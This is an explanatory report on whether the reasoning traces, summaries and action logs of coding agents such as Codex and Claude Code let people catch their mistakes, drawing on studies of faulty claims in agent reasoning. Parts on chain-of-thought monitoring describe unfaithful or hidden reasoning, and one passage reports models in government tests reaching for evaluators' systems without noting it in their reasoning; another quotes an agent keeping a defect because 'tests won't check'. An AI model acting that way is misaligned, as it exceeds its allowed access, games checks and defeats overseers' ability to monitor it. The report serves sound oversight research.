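# Whether Visible Reasoning Traces Let People Follow AI Coding Agents and Catch Their Mistakes

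## What does a coding agent show while it works, and what does it take to catch a mistake from it?

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Programmers give an agent a task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and then either watch it work or do something else. The agent usually shows short notes about its next step, a summary of its reasoning, the commands it runs and their output, and a closing message. A run's trace is everything a person can see of it.

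The trace matters because agents still make mistakes, often ones that are hard to notice. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that submit plausible patches (sets of code changes) that pass the agent's own checks but don't do what the task required. Someone reading the trace might spot such an error early, or spot one that isn't obvious in the finished code. Their chance of doing so depends on what the trace contains, who wrote each part, and what the reader does with it.

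### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's Codex follows. The user's request goes into a prompt along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then either requests a tool call, such as running a command, or writes a message to the user with no tool call in it, which ends the loop. If it requests a tool call, the harness (the ordinary software around the model) carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

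Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, write a run down as a sequence of triples:

T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)]

Here t is a thought in ordinary language, a is an action such as editing a file, and r is the result, such as the output of a test. The model writes the thought and the action, but not the result.

In an invented example, an online shop offers free shipping on orders of €50 or more, but a bug adds a €4.95 shipping charge to orders of exactly €50. A developer asks the agent to fix this at checkout and on the invoice without changing the tests. The agent posts a three-step plan (reproduce the failure, correct the price rule, rerun the tests) and starts.

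| Step | Text on the screen | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'll run the tests to see what fails." | Run all tests | 11 pass, 1 fails: a €50 order costs €4.95 to ship |
| 2 | "Now I'll find the shipping rule." | Search for the definition of `shipping_cost` | One match, in `shipping.py` |
| 3 | "Opening that file." | Read `shipping.py` | `if total > 50: return 0` |
| 4 | "Fixing the boundary. The comparison leaves out orders of exactly €50." | Change `>` to `>=` | File saved |
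| 5 | "Rerunning the tests." | Run all tests | 12 pass |
| 6 | "Orders of €50 or more now ship free at checkout and on invoices. All 12 tests pass." | None | The loop ends |

The bug is only half fixed, though nothing here looks wrong. `invoice.py`, which produces the shop's invoices, has its own copy of the rule with the same faulty `>`, and no test covers that copy. Before the edit in step 4, the model generated a longer text that the user never saw: "A total of 50 fails `> 50`, so use `>=`. Invoices have to change too. `invoice.py` calls `shipping_cost`, so this edit covers both." The last sentence is the mistake, and the shorter version on the screen left it out.

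### The records a run leaves

That small job produced seven kinds of record, and they don't all have the same writer.

| Record | Who or what writes it | In the shipping example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | The working model, before it acts or answers | The unseen text about `invoice.py` |
| Reasoning summary | A model, not necessarily the working one | The text in step 4 |
| Commentary | The working model, for the user | The notes in steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
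| Plan | The working model | The three-item list |
| Action log | The harness | Five tool calls and their results |
| Diff | A program that compares the files before and after | One line removed, one line added |
| Self-report | The working model | The message in step 6 |

The reasoning summary is the easiest of these to misunderstand, because it reads like the agent thinking aloud. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, explains that a different model writes the summary and that the working model never receives it. Bolin shows that in Codex, each piece of reasoning arrives as a summary and an encrypted block. The harness cannot read the block, but sends it back to the server on the next pass.

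The working model writes the commentary itself, but for an audience. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* recommends that developers label these intermediate messages to distinguish them from the final answer, since software may otherwise mistake a note written before a tool call for the finished reply. In an example of such a note from Anthropic's guide, the model reports that a retry never refreshes an expired token and names the file it is about to edit. A reader can check this claim against the code, so commentary too can show signs of a mistake.

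The self-report is also written separately. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says that the commentary collapses once the final answer appears, and suggests instructing the model to write that answer anew rather than copy its reasoning. This makes the message clearer, but a developer who comes back at the end sees newly written text, with the earlier notes collapsed.

The model chooses each command, but the harness records in the action log that the command ran and what it returned. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the software writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. The diff is also generated mechanically, but it shows only the lines that changed, not the lines that should have changed. In the shipping example, the one-line diff is correct but doesn't show that `invoice.py` also needed to change.

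### Four kinds of mistake

The half-fixed bug started with a false belief about the code. Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that the existing code already mapped every field of the form ITEMn.EMAIL. The code mapped only the first two, and the agent submitted a wrong patch. Its actions showed none of the usual warning signs, such as repeating the same action. We call such a statement a faulty claim, which is a checkable statement in the reasoning, about the task or the code, that the evidence contradicts. Claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes don't count. The sentence about `invoice.py` qualifies because anyone can open the file and look.

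An agent can understand every line of the code and still build the wrong thing if it misreads what the user wanted. For example, the shop might count the €50 before discounts while the agent takes it to mean after discounts. Wang and colleagues cover this kind of error by including what the task requires among their four types of checkable claims. The other three are how the original code behaves, where it falls short, and whether a proposed mechanism would do the job. They exclude claims about the agent's own edits, so their method finds errors of understanding but does little to show whether the agent acted properly or reported honestly.

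An agent can also act outside its instructions, which in the shipping example would mean editing the failing test until it passed. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes some conduct that went much further, in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). One model was given an unsolvable task that AISI had set up wrongly. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. Models in these tests often wrote nothing in their chain of thought about breaking the rules, and some wrote barely any reasoning for the step that AISI flagged.

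The remaining kind is a false statement about what was done, such as "all 12 tests pass" from an agent that ran only one of them. Such a statement need not be an attempt to mislead. Bouzenia and Pradel use the label "misinterpretation" for a thought that gets the preceding result wrong, such as "The bug was fixed" after the result "Test failed". A self-report based on that thought will be false but consistent with the reasoning behind it.

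Where to look for a mistake depends on its type. A reader can find a false belief by comparing the reasoning with the code, and a misread requirement by comparing the reasoning with the request. An out-of-bounds edit or command appears in the diff or the action log, whatever the reasoning contains. The reader can check a self-report against the action log. One mistake can also cause another, as when the false belief behind step 4 makes the closing message in step 6 wrong about invoices.

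### Faithful, monitorable, useful

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the model's action or answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer before generating the justification. It may need to generate the text to reach the answer, even though the words don't describe the underlying computation. Or it may encode hidden content in word choice or word order, where an ordinary reader won't see it. No single test detects all three. Researchers can check whether the text mentions something shown to have influenced the answer, alter the text to see whether performance drops, or reword it to see whether the exact wording carried hidden content.

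Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can detect a given property of the agent's behaviour from the evidence available. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it broadly, as how far people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) ties it to catching the agent when it does something undesirable. On either definition, the evidence includes actions as well as reasoning, and how monitorable an agent is depends on which property the observer wants to detect. The shipping run is highly monitorable for whether the agent edited the tests, but much less so for whether it misunderstood how invoices work.

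A third property is usefulness to a human reader. A trace is useful if it helps a person judge the agent's work more accurately, given the time and knowledge they actually have.

A trace can have any one of these properties without the others. If the screen had shown the full text of step 4, that text would have been faithful, since the belief about `invoice.py` did lead the agent to stop after one edit, but a developer new to the project would have accepted it and learned nothing. If an agent rewrites a test and describes the edit as tidying up, its reasoning is unfaithful, but the run is still monitorable because the diff shows the edit. A note written afterwards, listing which files the agent never opened, might have no connection to how the model reached its decision but could still send the developer straight to `invoice.py`. Readability is also separate, and Davies and Bearman propose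 scoring it from 0 to 4 regardless of whether the reasoning is correct or faithful. They mention an OpenAI incident report that included "plain-language interpretations" next to the agents' original reasoning, presumably because people could not follow the original.

### Five conditions for a catch

Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions. The chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning. It must be in readable human language. It must be faithful. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour. And access to the reasoning must add something over watching the actions alone. They wrote this for the oversight of dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, usually with another AI model doing the reading. For a developer who wants to catch an ordinary coding mistake, the chain needs some adapting:

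1. The mistake leaves a sign in the reasoning.
2. The sign reaches the screen.
3. A person looks.
4. The person recognises the sign as a mistake.
5. The person acts in time.

The first link combines Davies and Bearman's conditions that reasoning exist and that it be faithful. Readability belongs partly to the fourth link and partly to the second, since a sign in private shorthand hardly reaches anyone. Their single condition about the monitor becomes three because a person, unlike software, may stop watching. The chain leaves out their last condition, about added value, which is covered below as a comparison. They also point out that when several links look weak, the earliest broken one shows where monitoring first failed. In the shipping example, the second link broke first, because the model wrote the false sentence down but the summary omitted it.

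Honest mistakes are harder to recognise than misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) recommends reading the chain of thought for intent to misbehave, while warning that some misbehaviour will be missed. Intent may show in the wording, but an ordinary false belief reads just like a true one. If an agent wrongly writes "`invoice.py` calls `shipping_cost`", only someone who knows the file or checks it can tell that the claim is false. The reader also has to work out which errors matter, because agents recover from many of their faulty claims and some patches don't depend on them.

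The time a reader has to catch a mistake varies widely. In Claude Code, a user can press Escape to stop the agent, and the software saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, so the user can reverse a bad edit. Anthropic warns that these copies cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. For the shipping bug, post hoc review (checking the work after the run has ended) is early enough if it happens before the shop puts the new code into use. A reader has to catch a command that deletes customer records before it runs. In manual mode, Claude Code pauses to ask the user before it edits files or runs shell commands. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without prompting the user.

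Every link has to hold, so the chance of a catch is a product:

P(catch) = P(sign) × P(on screen | sign) × P(looks | on screen) × P(recognises | looks) × P(acts in time | recognises)

The bar means "given that the earlier links held", so the formula does not assume that the links are independent. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 for the sign, 0.8 for the screen, 0.7 for looking, 0.7 for recognising and 0.8 for acting in time. These numbers are invented and fairly generous, but their product is only about 0.25, which means a catch one time in four even though each step is likely to succeed. With 0.9 for every link, the product is still only 0.59.

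The product can never exceed its smallest factor, which limits how much improving the other factors can help. With the same invented numbers, a display that never lost a sign would raise the chance from 25% to 31%, and a developer who always looked would raise it to 36%. But if the mistake left a sign in the reasoning only 20% of the time, the chance could not exceed 20%, however good the display or diligent the developer. With the other figures unchanged, it would be about 6%.

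A developer can also find bugs without reading the reasoning trace. Suppose that reading the diff and running the tests would catch 40% of mistakes, which is another invented figure. If the trace revealed its 25% independently of those checks, the two together would catch 55%, so the trace would add 15 percentage points. If it revealed only mistakes that the diff would have revealed anyway, it would add nothing, however faithful and readable it was. Davies and Bearman's last condition calls for this comparison. The trace has the best chance of adding something when the mistake is an omission, like the one in `invoice.py`, because the missing code doesn't appear in the diff.

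## Is the text on the screen the agent's actual reasoning?

The text on the screen is usually not the agent's actual reasoning. When Claude Code or Codex runs its maker's own model, a developer can read at most a summary of the reasoning, and Claude Code hides even that until the developer asks for it. To read the raw chain of thought, a developer generally needs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

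### What each product shows by default

Claude Code's `showThinkingSummaries` setting is off by default. While it is off, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, Anthropic's servers redact each block of reasoning and the terminal shows a collapsed stub. To see the full summaries, a developer has to turn the setting on and then press Ctrl+O to expand them. Anthropic charges for the hidden text whether the setting is on or off.

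Other companies' software reaches Anthropic's models through an API (a programming interface) with three display settings for reasoning, none of which returns the raw text. "Summarized" returns a summary, and "omitted" returns an empty field. "Updates", which is still in beta, returns only the short progress notes that some models write between tool calls.

Anthropic has made "omitted" the default on all its Claude 5 models. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* said that Claude 4 models returned a summary whose first few lines were more detailed than the rest. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* shows that by April 2026 omission was the default on Claude Mythos Preview. So within about a year, a developer who used each new model's default settings went from getting a summary with a detailed opening to getting an empty field.

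Codex shows more. In OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, from May 2026, the options to hide reasoning and to show raw reasoning are both off by default, so users see summaries, which they can make concise or detailed or turn off. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* adds that raw reasoning is shown only "when the active model emits it". With OpenAI's own models, Codex receives the summary and the encrypted block that Bolin described, so there is no raw text to show.

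Google adopted a similar arrangement in 2025. Its Gemini API returns summaries of the model's thoughts if a developer requests them, along with encrypted "thought signatures" that the developer's software sends back on the next turn.

Open-weight models are the exception because users can run them on their own computers, where no company can withhold the raw reasoning. Codex can run these models locally through programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, and a developer can then see the raw reasoning by switching on `show_raw_agent_reasoning`, which is off by default. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still withhold the model's reasoning.

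| Setup | Reasoning shown by default | What the user can turn on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A collapsed stub | Summaries |
| Anthropic's API, Claude 5 models | An empty field | Summaries, or progress notes alone |
| Codex with OpenAI's models | Summaries, where the model supplies them | More detailed summaries |
| Codex with a local open-weight model | No raw text | Raw text, where the model emits it |

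These defaults make the sign of a mistake less likely to reach the screen, which is the second link in the chain and had an invented probability of 0.8. On Claude Code's default settings, a sign in the reasoning reaches the screen only if the model repeats it in its commentary or closing message. If the model did that one time in ten and nothing else changed, the chance of catching the mistake from the trace would fall from 25% to about 3%.

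### How the encrypted block works

A model needs its earlier reasoning on each new pass through the loop, so the software has to carry that reasoning along without letting the computer's owner read it. Anthropic's method works as follows, using step 4 of the shipping example:

1. The model generates its full reasoning, including the false sentence about `invoice.py`, and then asks to edit `shipping.py`.
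2. Anthropic's server encrypts the full reasoning and puts it in a field called the signature.
3. If the display is set to "summarized", a different model writes a shorter version for the readable field. If it is set to "omitted", the server leaves that field empty.
4. The server sends the block and the tool request to the harness on the developer's machine. The developer can read the summary, if there is one, but not the signature.
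5. The harness edits the file, then sends the block back unchanged along with the result.
6. The server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning back into the prompt, and the model carries on.

So when the agent reruns the tests and writes its closing message, the false sentence is still in its prompt, though the developer has never seen it. The summary has no effect on this. The server ignores anything a developer's software writes into an empty readable field before sending the block back, so nobody can correct the agent by editing the text on the screen.

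In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening Claude Code's session logs to inspect the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. Asking the model to reveal its internal reasoning in an ordinary reply may not work either, because Anthropic's API may refuse such requests on several recent models. It labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction".

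The encrypted reasoning can also disappear without the user noticing. Only the model that produced a block of reasoning, and certain other models, can read it. If a developer switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 mid-conversation, the API drops the reasoning from earlier turns and reports no error. Switching in the other direction on Anthropic's own API keeps it. If the agent seemed to forget why it had made an earlier choice after its reasoning was dropped, the developer would have little evidence of the cause, because the reasoning was hidden to begin with.

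OpenAI's encrypted blocks serve much the same purpose. A user quotes the company's API reference in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One use case listed in the reference is customers whose data OpenAI doesn't store, including those in its zero data retention program. Because the server keeps no copy, the reasoning has to be sent to the customer's machine and back.

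### What a summary can lose

Anthropic says that its summaries of a model's reasoning preserve the key ideas. When the reasoning is short, a summary can include nearly all of it. In the company's sample, a model finds the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, and the summary gives every division, starting with 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, so anyone can check it line by line.

Long reasoning about a codebase is harder to shorten safely. Anthropic says that a model that is thinking restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. A summary that gives only the outcome omits these steps, so readers lose several chances to notice a mistake. The restatement would reveal a misread requirement, such as "€50 after discounts", and the checks would show what the model had looked at and what it had only assumed.

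The shipping agent's false claim about `invoice.py` was a supporting point, so a summariser could leave it out and still preserve the key idea. A summariser could also easily drop a hedge, turning "`invoice.py` probably calls `shipping_cost`" into "updating the rule for checkout and invoices", and the reader would no longer see the uncertainty that might have prompted them to check.

A summary can also add mistakes, which the working model can't correct because it never sees the summary. A false statement on the screen might come from the summariser alone, so an agent with a sound plan could look confused. A developer who spots a suspicious line has to check the code or the action log to find out whether the agent made the mistake.

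Anthropic's API can summarise even the progress updates that Claude models write for the user. It returns a summary, normally a sentence or two, while the model gets its full update back on the next pass. In "summarized" mode, these summaries look the same as summaries of reasoning, so a reader can't be sure whether a line condenses the model's reasoning or an update it wrote for the user.

Anthropic also sometimes withholds parts of the reasoning for safety, returning them as encrypted blocks. It bills for the full reasoning, so users can still estimate how much text is missing, though not what it contained. If a three-line summary comes with a charge for thousands of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), most of the reasoning never reached the screen.

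### Three disputes over what to show

In February 2026, version 2.1.20 of Claude Code collapsed file names in its running display. This hid part of the log of the agent's actions, which is more dependable than any account of its reasoning. In the shipping example, a developer who knows the shop's code might notice from the file names that the agent opened `shipping.py` but not `invoice.py`. They couldn't tell this from a line showing only that the agent had read one file.

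As of late November 2026, Claude Code still collapses each tool call by default into a short summary, such as the command and a line count of its output. Ctrl+O expands the whole transcript, and the `verbose` setting shows the full input and output of every call as it happens. Developers can therefore see these details if they know they are available, but they can't recover the raw reasoning.

The next dispute was about whether hiding the reasoning had made the agent worse. According to *Claude Code Configuration*, a set of personal notes, Claude Code has hidden thinking summaries by default since version 2.1.69, which reduces delay. Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD linked the hidden thinking to worse work by the agent. Anthropic replied that the setting changed only the display.

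The design supports Anthropic on that narrow point. The full reasoning still goes into the signature, the server returns it to the model, and the customer pays for it. Hiding it can also mislead people who measure it, because the transcripts that Claude Code saves contain no readable thinking when summaries are off. *Claude Code Configuration* warns that analysis tools may then wrongly conclude that the model is thinking less. This setting would also help explain why recorded sessions so rarely contain thinking text.

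Laurenzo could still be right that the agent's work got worse, even if Anthropic is right about the setting. A separate control, the effort level, governs how much the model thinks, and its default varies by model. Claude Code currently uses medium for Opus 5.5 and high for most others. Lowering the effort could make an agent less thorough without changing the display, and a decline could coincide with the hiding of the text but have another cause. For anyone outside the company, the hidden text would have been the most direct evidence of whether the work had declined.

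In June 2026, Codex began encrypting the instructions it gives to subagents, which the main agent launches to handle parts of a job. Codex has these multi-agent tools on by default and allows up to six agent threads at once. An instruction to a subagent is more like a work order than reasoning, because it determines what another agent will do.

Suppose the shipping agent had handed the invoices to a subagent with the message "Invoices already use the shared rule, so just confirm that the tests pass." The subagent would run the tests and truthfully report success. Its commands would look fine, because the mistake would be in the encrypted message, which the developer couldn't read. A reviewer who can't see the instruction can't tell whether a subagent misunderstood its task or correctly carried out a bad one. In that respect, encrypting instructions hinders the reviewer more than omitting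 a summary does.

### Reasons for hiding and reasons for looking

Some reasons for hiding reasoning text justify hiding more of it than others. Anthropic gives a broad reason for summarising, "preventing misuse". In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, a Hacker News discussion, one commenter wonders whether the company wants to prevent distillation, which means training another model on the copied text, and suggests that it may also not want to answer for passing thoughts that nobody has vetted. Anthropic's "reasoning_extraction" refusals fit the theory about copying, but they would also make sense for a company worried about lawsuits or embarrassment.

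Anthropic also states that omitting the reasoning text lets the answer start to appear sooner, because the server doesn't have to stream the reasoning first. The price stays the same. Speed is a fair reason to omit the text by default in software that wouldn't display it anyway, but it doesn't explain why developers who are happy to wait can't have the raw version.

The best argument for collapsing tool calls is noise, since the few lines that matter are hard to find in a full listing of a long run. An expandable display already solves this problem, so noise doesn't justify encrypting anything.

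The encrypted block leaves the server partly for privacy reasons. It lets the model keep its reasoning between requests for customers who don't want OpenAI to store their data. But privacy doesn't explain why customers can't decrypt a block that contains their own data. Of all these reasons, only preventing misuse would justify withholding the raw text from every paying user, and Anthropic explains that reason least.

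One reason developers want to see more is to stop the agent before it builds an hour of work on a bad assumption. File names and progress updates may be enough for that, but Anthropic warns that its models write fewer updates at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls. Those are likely to be the runs where a bad assumption would waste the most work.

Security is another concern. An agent may read a web page or file in which an attacker has planted instructions, which is known as prompt injection. A full action log matters more here than a full chain of thought, because the log would include any suspicious command. The reasoning could still give an earlier warning if the model wrote down that it was about to follow the planted text. A Hacker News commenter also objected to paying for tokens that customers can't read.

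Reasoning traces are harder to use for an audit, because the auditor reads them after the run has ended. A team that wants reasoning summaries in Claude Code's saved transcripts has to turn them on before the agent starts. Even then, the transcript will contain a summary written by another model, along with an encrypted copy of the original reasoning that the team can't read.

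## Do an agent's mistakes show up in its reasoning?

An agent's mistakes usually show up in its reasoning, at least in open-weight models. Wang and colleagues traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches (68%) to false statements in the agent's reasoning. But agents also wrote false statements in almost every run that succeeded. A false statement is therefore weak evidence that a patch is wrong, though it can explain a failure the developer already knows about.

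### Tracing a bad patch to a false belief

Two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models each attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems from real software projects. All four ran in the same simple harness, mini-swe-agent. Their patches passed the benchmark's tests in 212 of the 400 runs and failed in the other 188. The analysis then went through five stages:

1. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the raw reasoning one step at a time and listed every checkable claim about the task or the code, with an exact quotation for each. It saw neither the correct patch nor the test results, so it couldn't choose claims with hindsight.
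2. The same model sorted each claim into one of the study's four types.
3. An agent built on GPT-5.6-Luna checked each claim against the original code, the task description and the documentation of any outside software the project used. It could also run tests. It marked each claim as supported, refuted (and therefore faulty) or unresolved.
4. For each failed run, one of two researchers wrote an edit that repaired the patch, which revealed its defects. The researcher then searched the whole chain of thought for faulty claims behind those defects. A faulty claim is "key" if correcting it would have given the agent a chance to avoid a defect.
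5. The researchers took the run back to the moment before the agent submitted its patch, sent a message correcting one key claim, and asked the agent to revise its work. They then checked whether the new patch fixed the linked defect.

One run involved iptables, a Linux firewall program that groups its rules into chains. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote that whenever a check for a rule failed, the software also had to check whether the chain existed. The second check is necessary only for chains that users create. The checking agent refuted the claim with the iptables manual and its own test. When the researchers explained this just before submission, the model dropped the redundant check for built-in chains, and its patch passed.

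### A sound procedure with one false belief

In the ITEMn.EMAIL case, n stands for a number, so the name covers a series of fields. The agent believed the existing code already mapped every field in the series, but the code mapped only the first two. The agent therefore had no reason to extend the mapping, and its patch was wrong.

A quick check might have made the claim look true. A developer who searched the code for these fields would have found two working mappings and could easily have stopped there. They would have seen the error only if they noticed that the series ended at two or tried a third field.

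By the paper's definitions, this is an overgeneralisation, meaning that the agent states a claim for all cases when it holds in only some. The shipping agent's sentence about `invoice.py` is a simpler misstatement, because the file exists but doesn't do what the agent wrote.

### How often the claims were false

An average run had 70 steps and nearly 25,000 tokens of reasoning, with 191 checkable claims. The passages containing those claims made up only 18.5% of the text. In the rest, the agent mostly planned edits, navigated the project and tracked its progress.

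The checking agent refuted 11.2% of the 76,537 claims. Two researchers reviewed 896 of the refuted claims, from 40 runs, and agreed with the agent on 773, or 86.3%. Multiplying 11.2% by 0.863 gives an estimated error rate of 9.6%. This is a minimum, because the researchers didn't look for faulty claims that the checking agent had wrongly accepted or left unresolved.

There is some evidence that the checking agent missed few of the important claims. When the researchers searched the failed runs themselves, they found 182 key claims, of which the agent had already refuted 150 (82.4%). The earlier extraction stage was more accurate, with 93.3% of a sample of 2,149 extracted claims valid and of the right type. However, the researchers mostly divided this checking between them. Both judged the same refuted claims in only two runs, and they agreed closely on those 45 claims.

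| What the claim is about | Share of all claims | Refuted by the checking agent | Share of the 182 key claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the original code behaves | 43.9% | 13.5% | 37.9% |
| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% | 33.5% |
| Whether a mechanism would work | 22.0% | 14.7% | 27.5% |
| Where the original code falls short | 2.3% | At least 10.2% | 1.1% |

The agents understood their instructions better than they understood the code. They could usually read a requirement in the task description, but they had to work out how the code behaved from the parts they had opened. Of the faulty claims the researchers confirmed, more than half named the right thing but misstated what it did, and only 11.3% referred to the wrong thing or to something that didn't exist.

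In one such case, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a validation method to the settings for Redis, a data store, and wrote that the program would call this method when it loaded its configuration. The program validated only the top-level sections, so it never called the method and still accepted invalid settings. A reader who looked up each name in that claim would have found nothing wrong.

Wrong claims about requirements made up only about 16% of the refuted claims but a third of the key ones. By a rough calculation from these figures, a wrong claim about the requirements was about three times as likely to be key as one about the existing code. The person who set the task is well placed to notice that the agent has misread it, which is encouraging for human readers.

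NodeBB is forum software that lets administrators reserve certain tags. While working on its code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash considered whether reserved tags should be case-sensitive and settled on "Probably exact," meaning that they should. But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before saving it, so with the agent's patch, an ordinary user could type LOCKED and create the reserved tag `locked`. Someone who knew the software might have caught the mistake by reading the agent's reasoning.

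### What a perfect reader would face

Imagine a reader who checks all 191 claims in an average run and judges every one correctly. At an error rate of 9.6%, they would find about 18 faulty claims. Now suppose that they reject any patch whose reasoning contains a faulty claim. The checking agent's verdicts give a good idea of what would happen:

| Outcome of the run | At least one faulty claim | No faulty claim | Total |
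|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 186 | 2 | 188 |
| Succeeded | 205 | 7 | 212 |
| Total | 391 | 9 | 400 |

A reader who rejected every patch with a faulty claim in its trace would reject 186 of the 188 bad patches, but also 205 of the 212 that passed. Before reading any traces, they would know that 47.0% of runs had failed (188 of 400). Among runs with a faulty claim, 47.6% failed (186 of 391), so finding one would raise their estimate of failure by less than one percentage point.

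Counting the faulty claims helps only a little more. Failed runs averaged 25.2 refuted claims and successful runs averaged 17.9, but mostly because the agents made more claims of every kind when they failed. The two runs with the most refuted claims, 128 each, both succeeded. On the 38 tasks that some models solved and others didn't, the error rate was 1.9 percentage points higher in the failed runs, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

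Counting faulty claims could also mislead someone comparing models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 64 tasks, compared with 43 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but made 60% more faulty claims. It also wrote nearly four times as much reasoning, and may have been reasoning about harder questions.

A reader could instead check whether each faulty claim damages the patch. In the failed runs, the checking agent refuted 4,741 claims and the researchers found 182 key ones, about one for every 26 refuted. A reader who didn't know which runs had failed would have to search all 400. Those contained roughly 7,400 faulty claims after allowing for the checking agent's false alarms, so only about one in 40 was key. Sending the agent a correction for every faulty claim would mean about 39 unnecessary messages for each one that addressed a known defect.

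Many faulty claims do no harm because the agent notices the mistake. Qwen3.8 assumed that a version-comparison function would treat 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then corrected itself when its own check failed. Other agents often recover from errors too. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs by seven models and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Other faulty claims are never corrected but do no harm because the patch doesn't rely on them.

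Some of the apparent false alarms pointed to real mistakes, however, because a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. In one run that counted as a success, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept code with an unwanted side effect because "tests won't check". A reader who objected to that line would have been right, but the objection would count as a false alarm in the figures above.

Wang and colleagues suggest watching for remarks like that one and hedges such as "Probably exact", which can mark a guess that the agent never checked. Hedges may be a poor guide on their own. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on general questions, not coding, and found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. Hedging scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is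 perfect.

### Reading the reasoning after a failure

Once a test has failed or a user has reported a bug, the reader knows the patch is wrong and can use the failure to find the belief behind it. For example, if an ordinary forum user had managed to create the `locked` tag, a developer could search the reasoning for mentions of tags and soon reach the agent's question about case, and the other faulty claims in the run would hardly matter.

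Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, measured how much a failed test helps find an agent's mistake. They built an AI tool that looks for the earliest decisive mistake in a failed run. Across 102 failed runs averaging about 52 steps each, the tool identified the exact step in 52.0%. Without the component that first uses the failed test to work out where the trouble probably lies, it did so in 34.3%.

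Recognising trouble during a run is harder. Zhao and colleagues gave a monitor model the opening part of each run and asked whether the agent had already passed the point after which it never recovered. The monitor's yes answers were correct 82% of the time, but it identified at most 28.8% of the runs that had passed that point. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures in advance. The decisive mistake typically came at step 7 and the first outward sign of failure at about step 16, so a reader who waits for an error message may have several steps of work to undo.

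Agents could often repair a defect once they were given a correct diagnosis. Wang and colleagues corrected each of the 182 key claims separately, and the agent fixed the linked defect in 162 cases (89.0%). The two newer models fixed it every time. The repairs were small, with a median of 13 changed lines, compared with 101 for the original patches.

Only 34 of these 182 corrections led to more passing tests, and only 21 solved the task. Some patches had other defects, and sometimes the tests didn't cover the behaviour the agent had fixed. Correcting every key claim at once solved 22 of the 188 failed runs, which would raise the models' average success rate from 53.0% to 58.5%.

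The 89.0% figure is also probably higher than an ordinary reader could achieve. The researchers had repaired each patch before they wrote their corrections, so they knew which claim to address and what the truth was. The researcher who identified a claim also judged whether the agent had fixed the defect.

Another difficulty is that the message told the agent both that something was wrong and what it was. Wang and colleagues report no comparison in which the agent was only asked to look again. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested roughly that on other tasks in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. When told only that verification had failed, agents repaired between a tenth and a half of their mistakes in one round, depending on the model and the set-up. Part of the 89.0% might therefore come from the prompt to look again.

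The explanation probably accounted for most of the improvement, though. Cuadron and Gupta found that, for two models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare rejection for three rounds. The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable, because Cuadron and Gupta required the tests to pass, while Wang and colleagues looked for a fix to one defect.

Correcting the agent earlier may achieve more. Wang, Xie and Huo took 30 failed runs, replaced the reasoning or the edit at the decisive step, and let the agent continue from there. All 30 runs then succeeded. These were simpler failures, because they had collected only runs with exactly one failed test, but the agent could also build the rest of its patch on a correct belief. Neither experiment settles whether the original reasoning was faithful, in the sense that the original sentence caused the original edit.

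### The bad patches with no traced claim

In 61 of the 188 failed runs, the researchers found no faulty claim that they could link directly to a defect. Sometimes the agent had reasoned correctly and then made a mistake while editing. DeepSeek-V3.2 planned to move the function `solr_update` into a new file. It deleted the function from the old file and added code to import it from the new one, but never put it there. Qwen3.6 wrote a patch by hand and gave the length of one section as 77 lines when it had 81. The submitted file was cut short and the software wouldn't build, although the file had worked in the agent's own environment.

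No amount of checking the agent's beliefs about the task would have caught these slips, but simply building or running the submitted code would.

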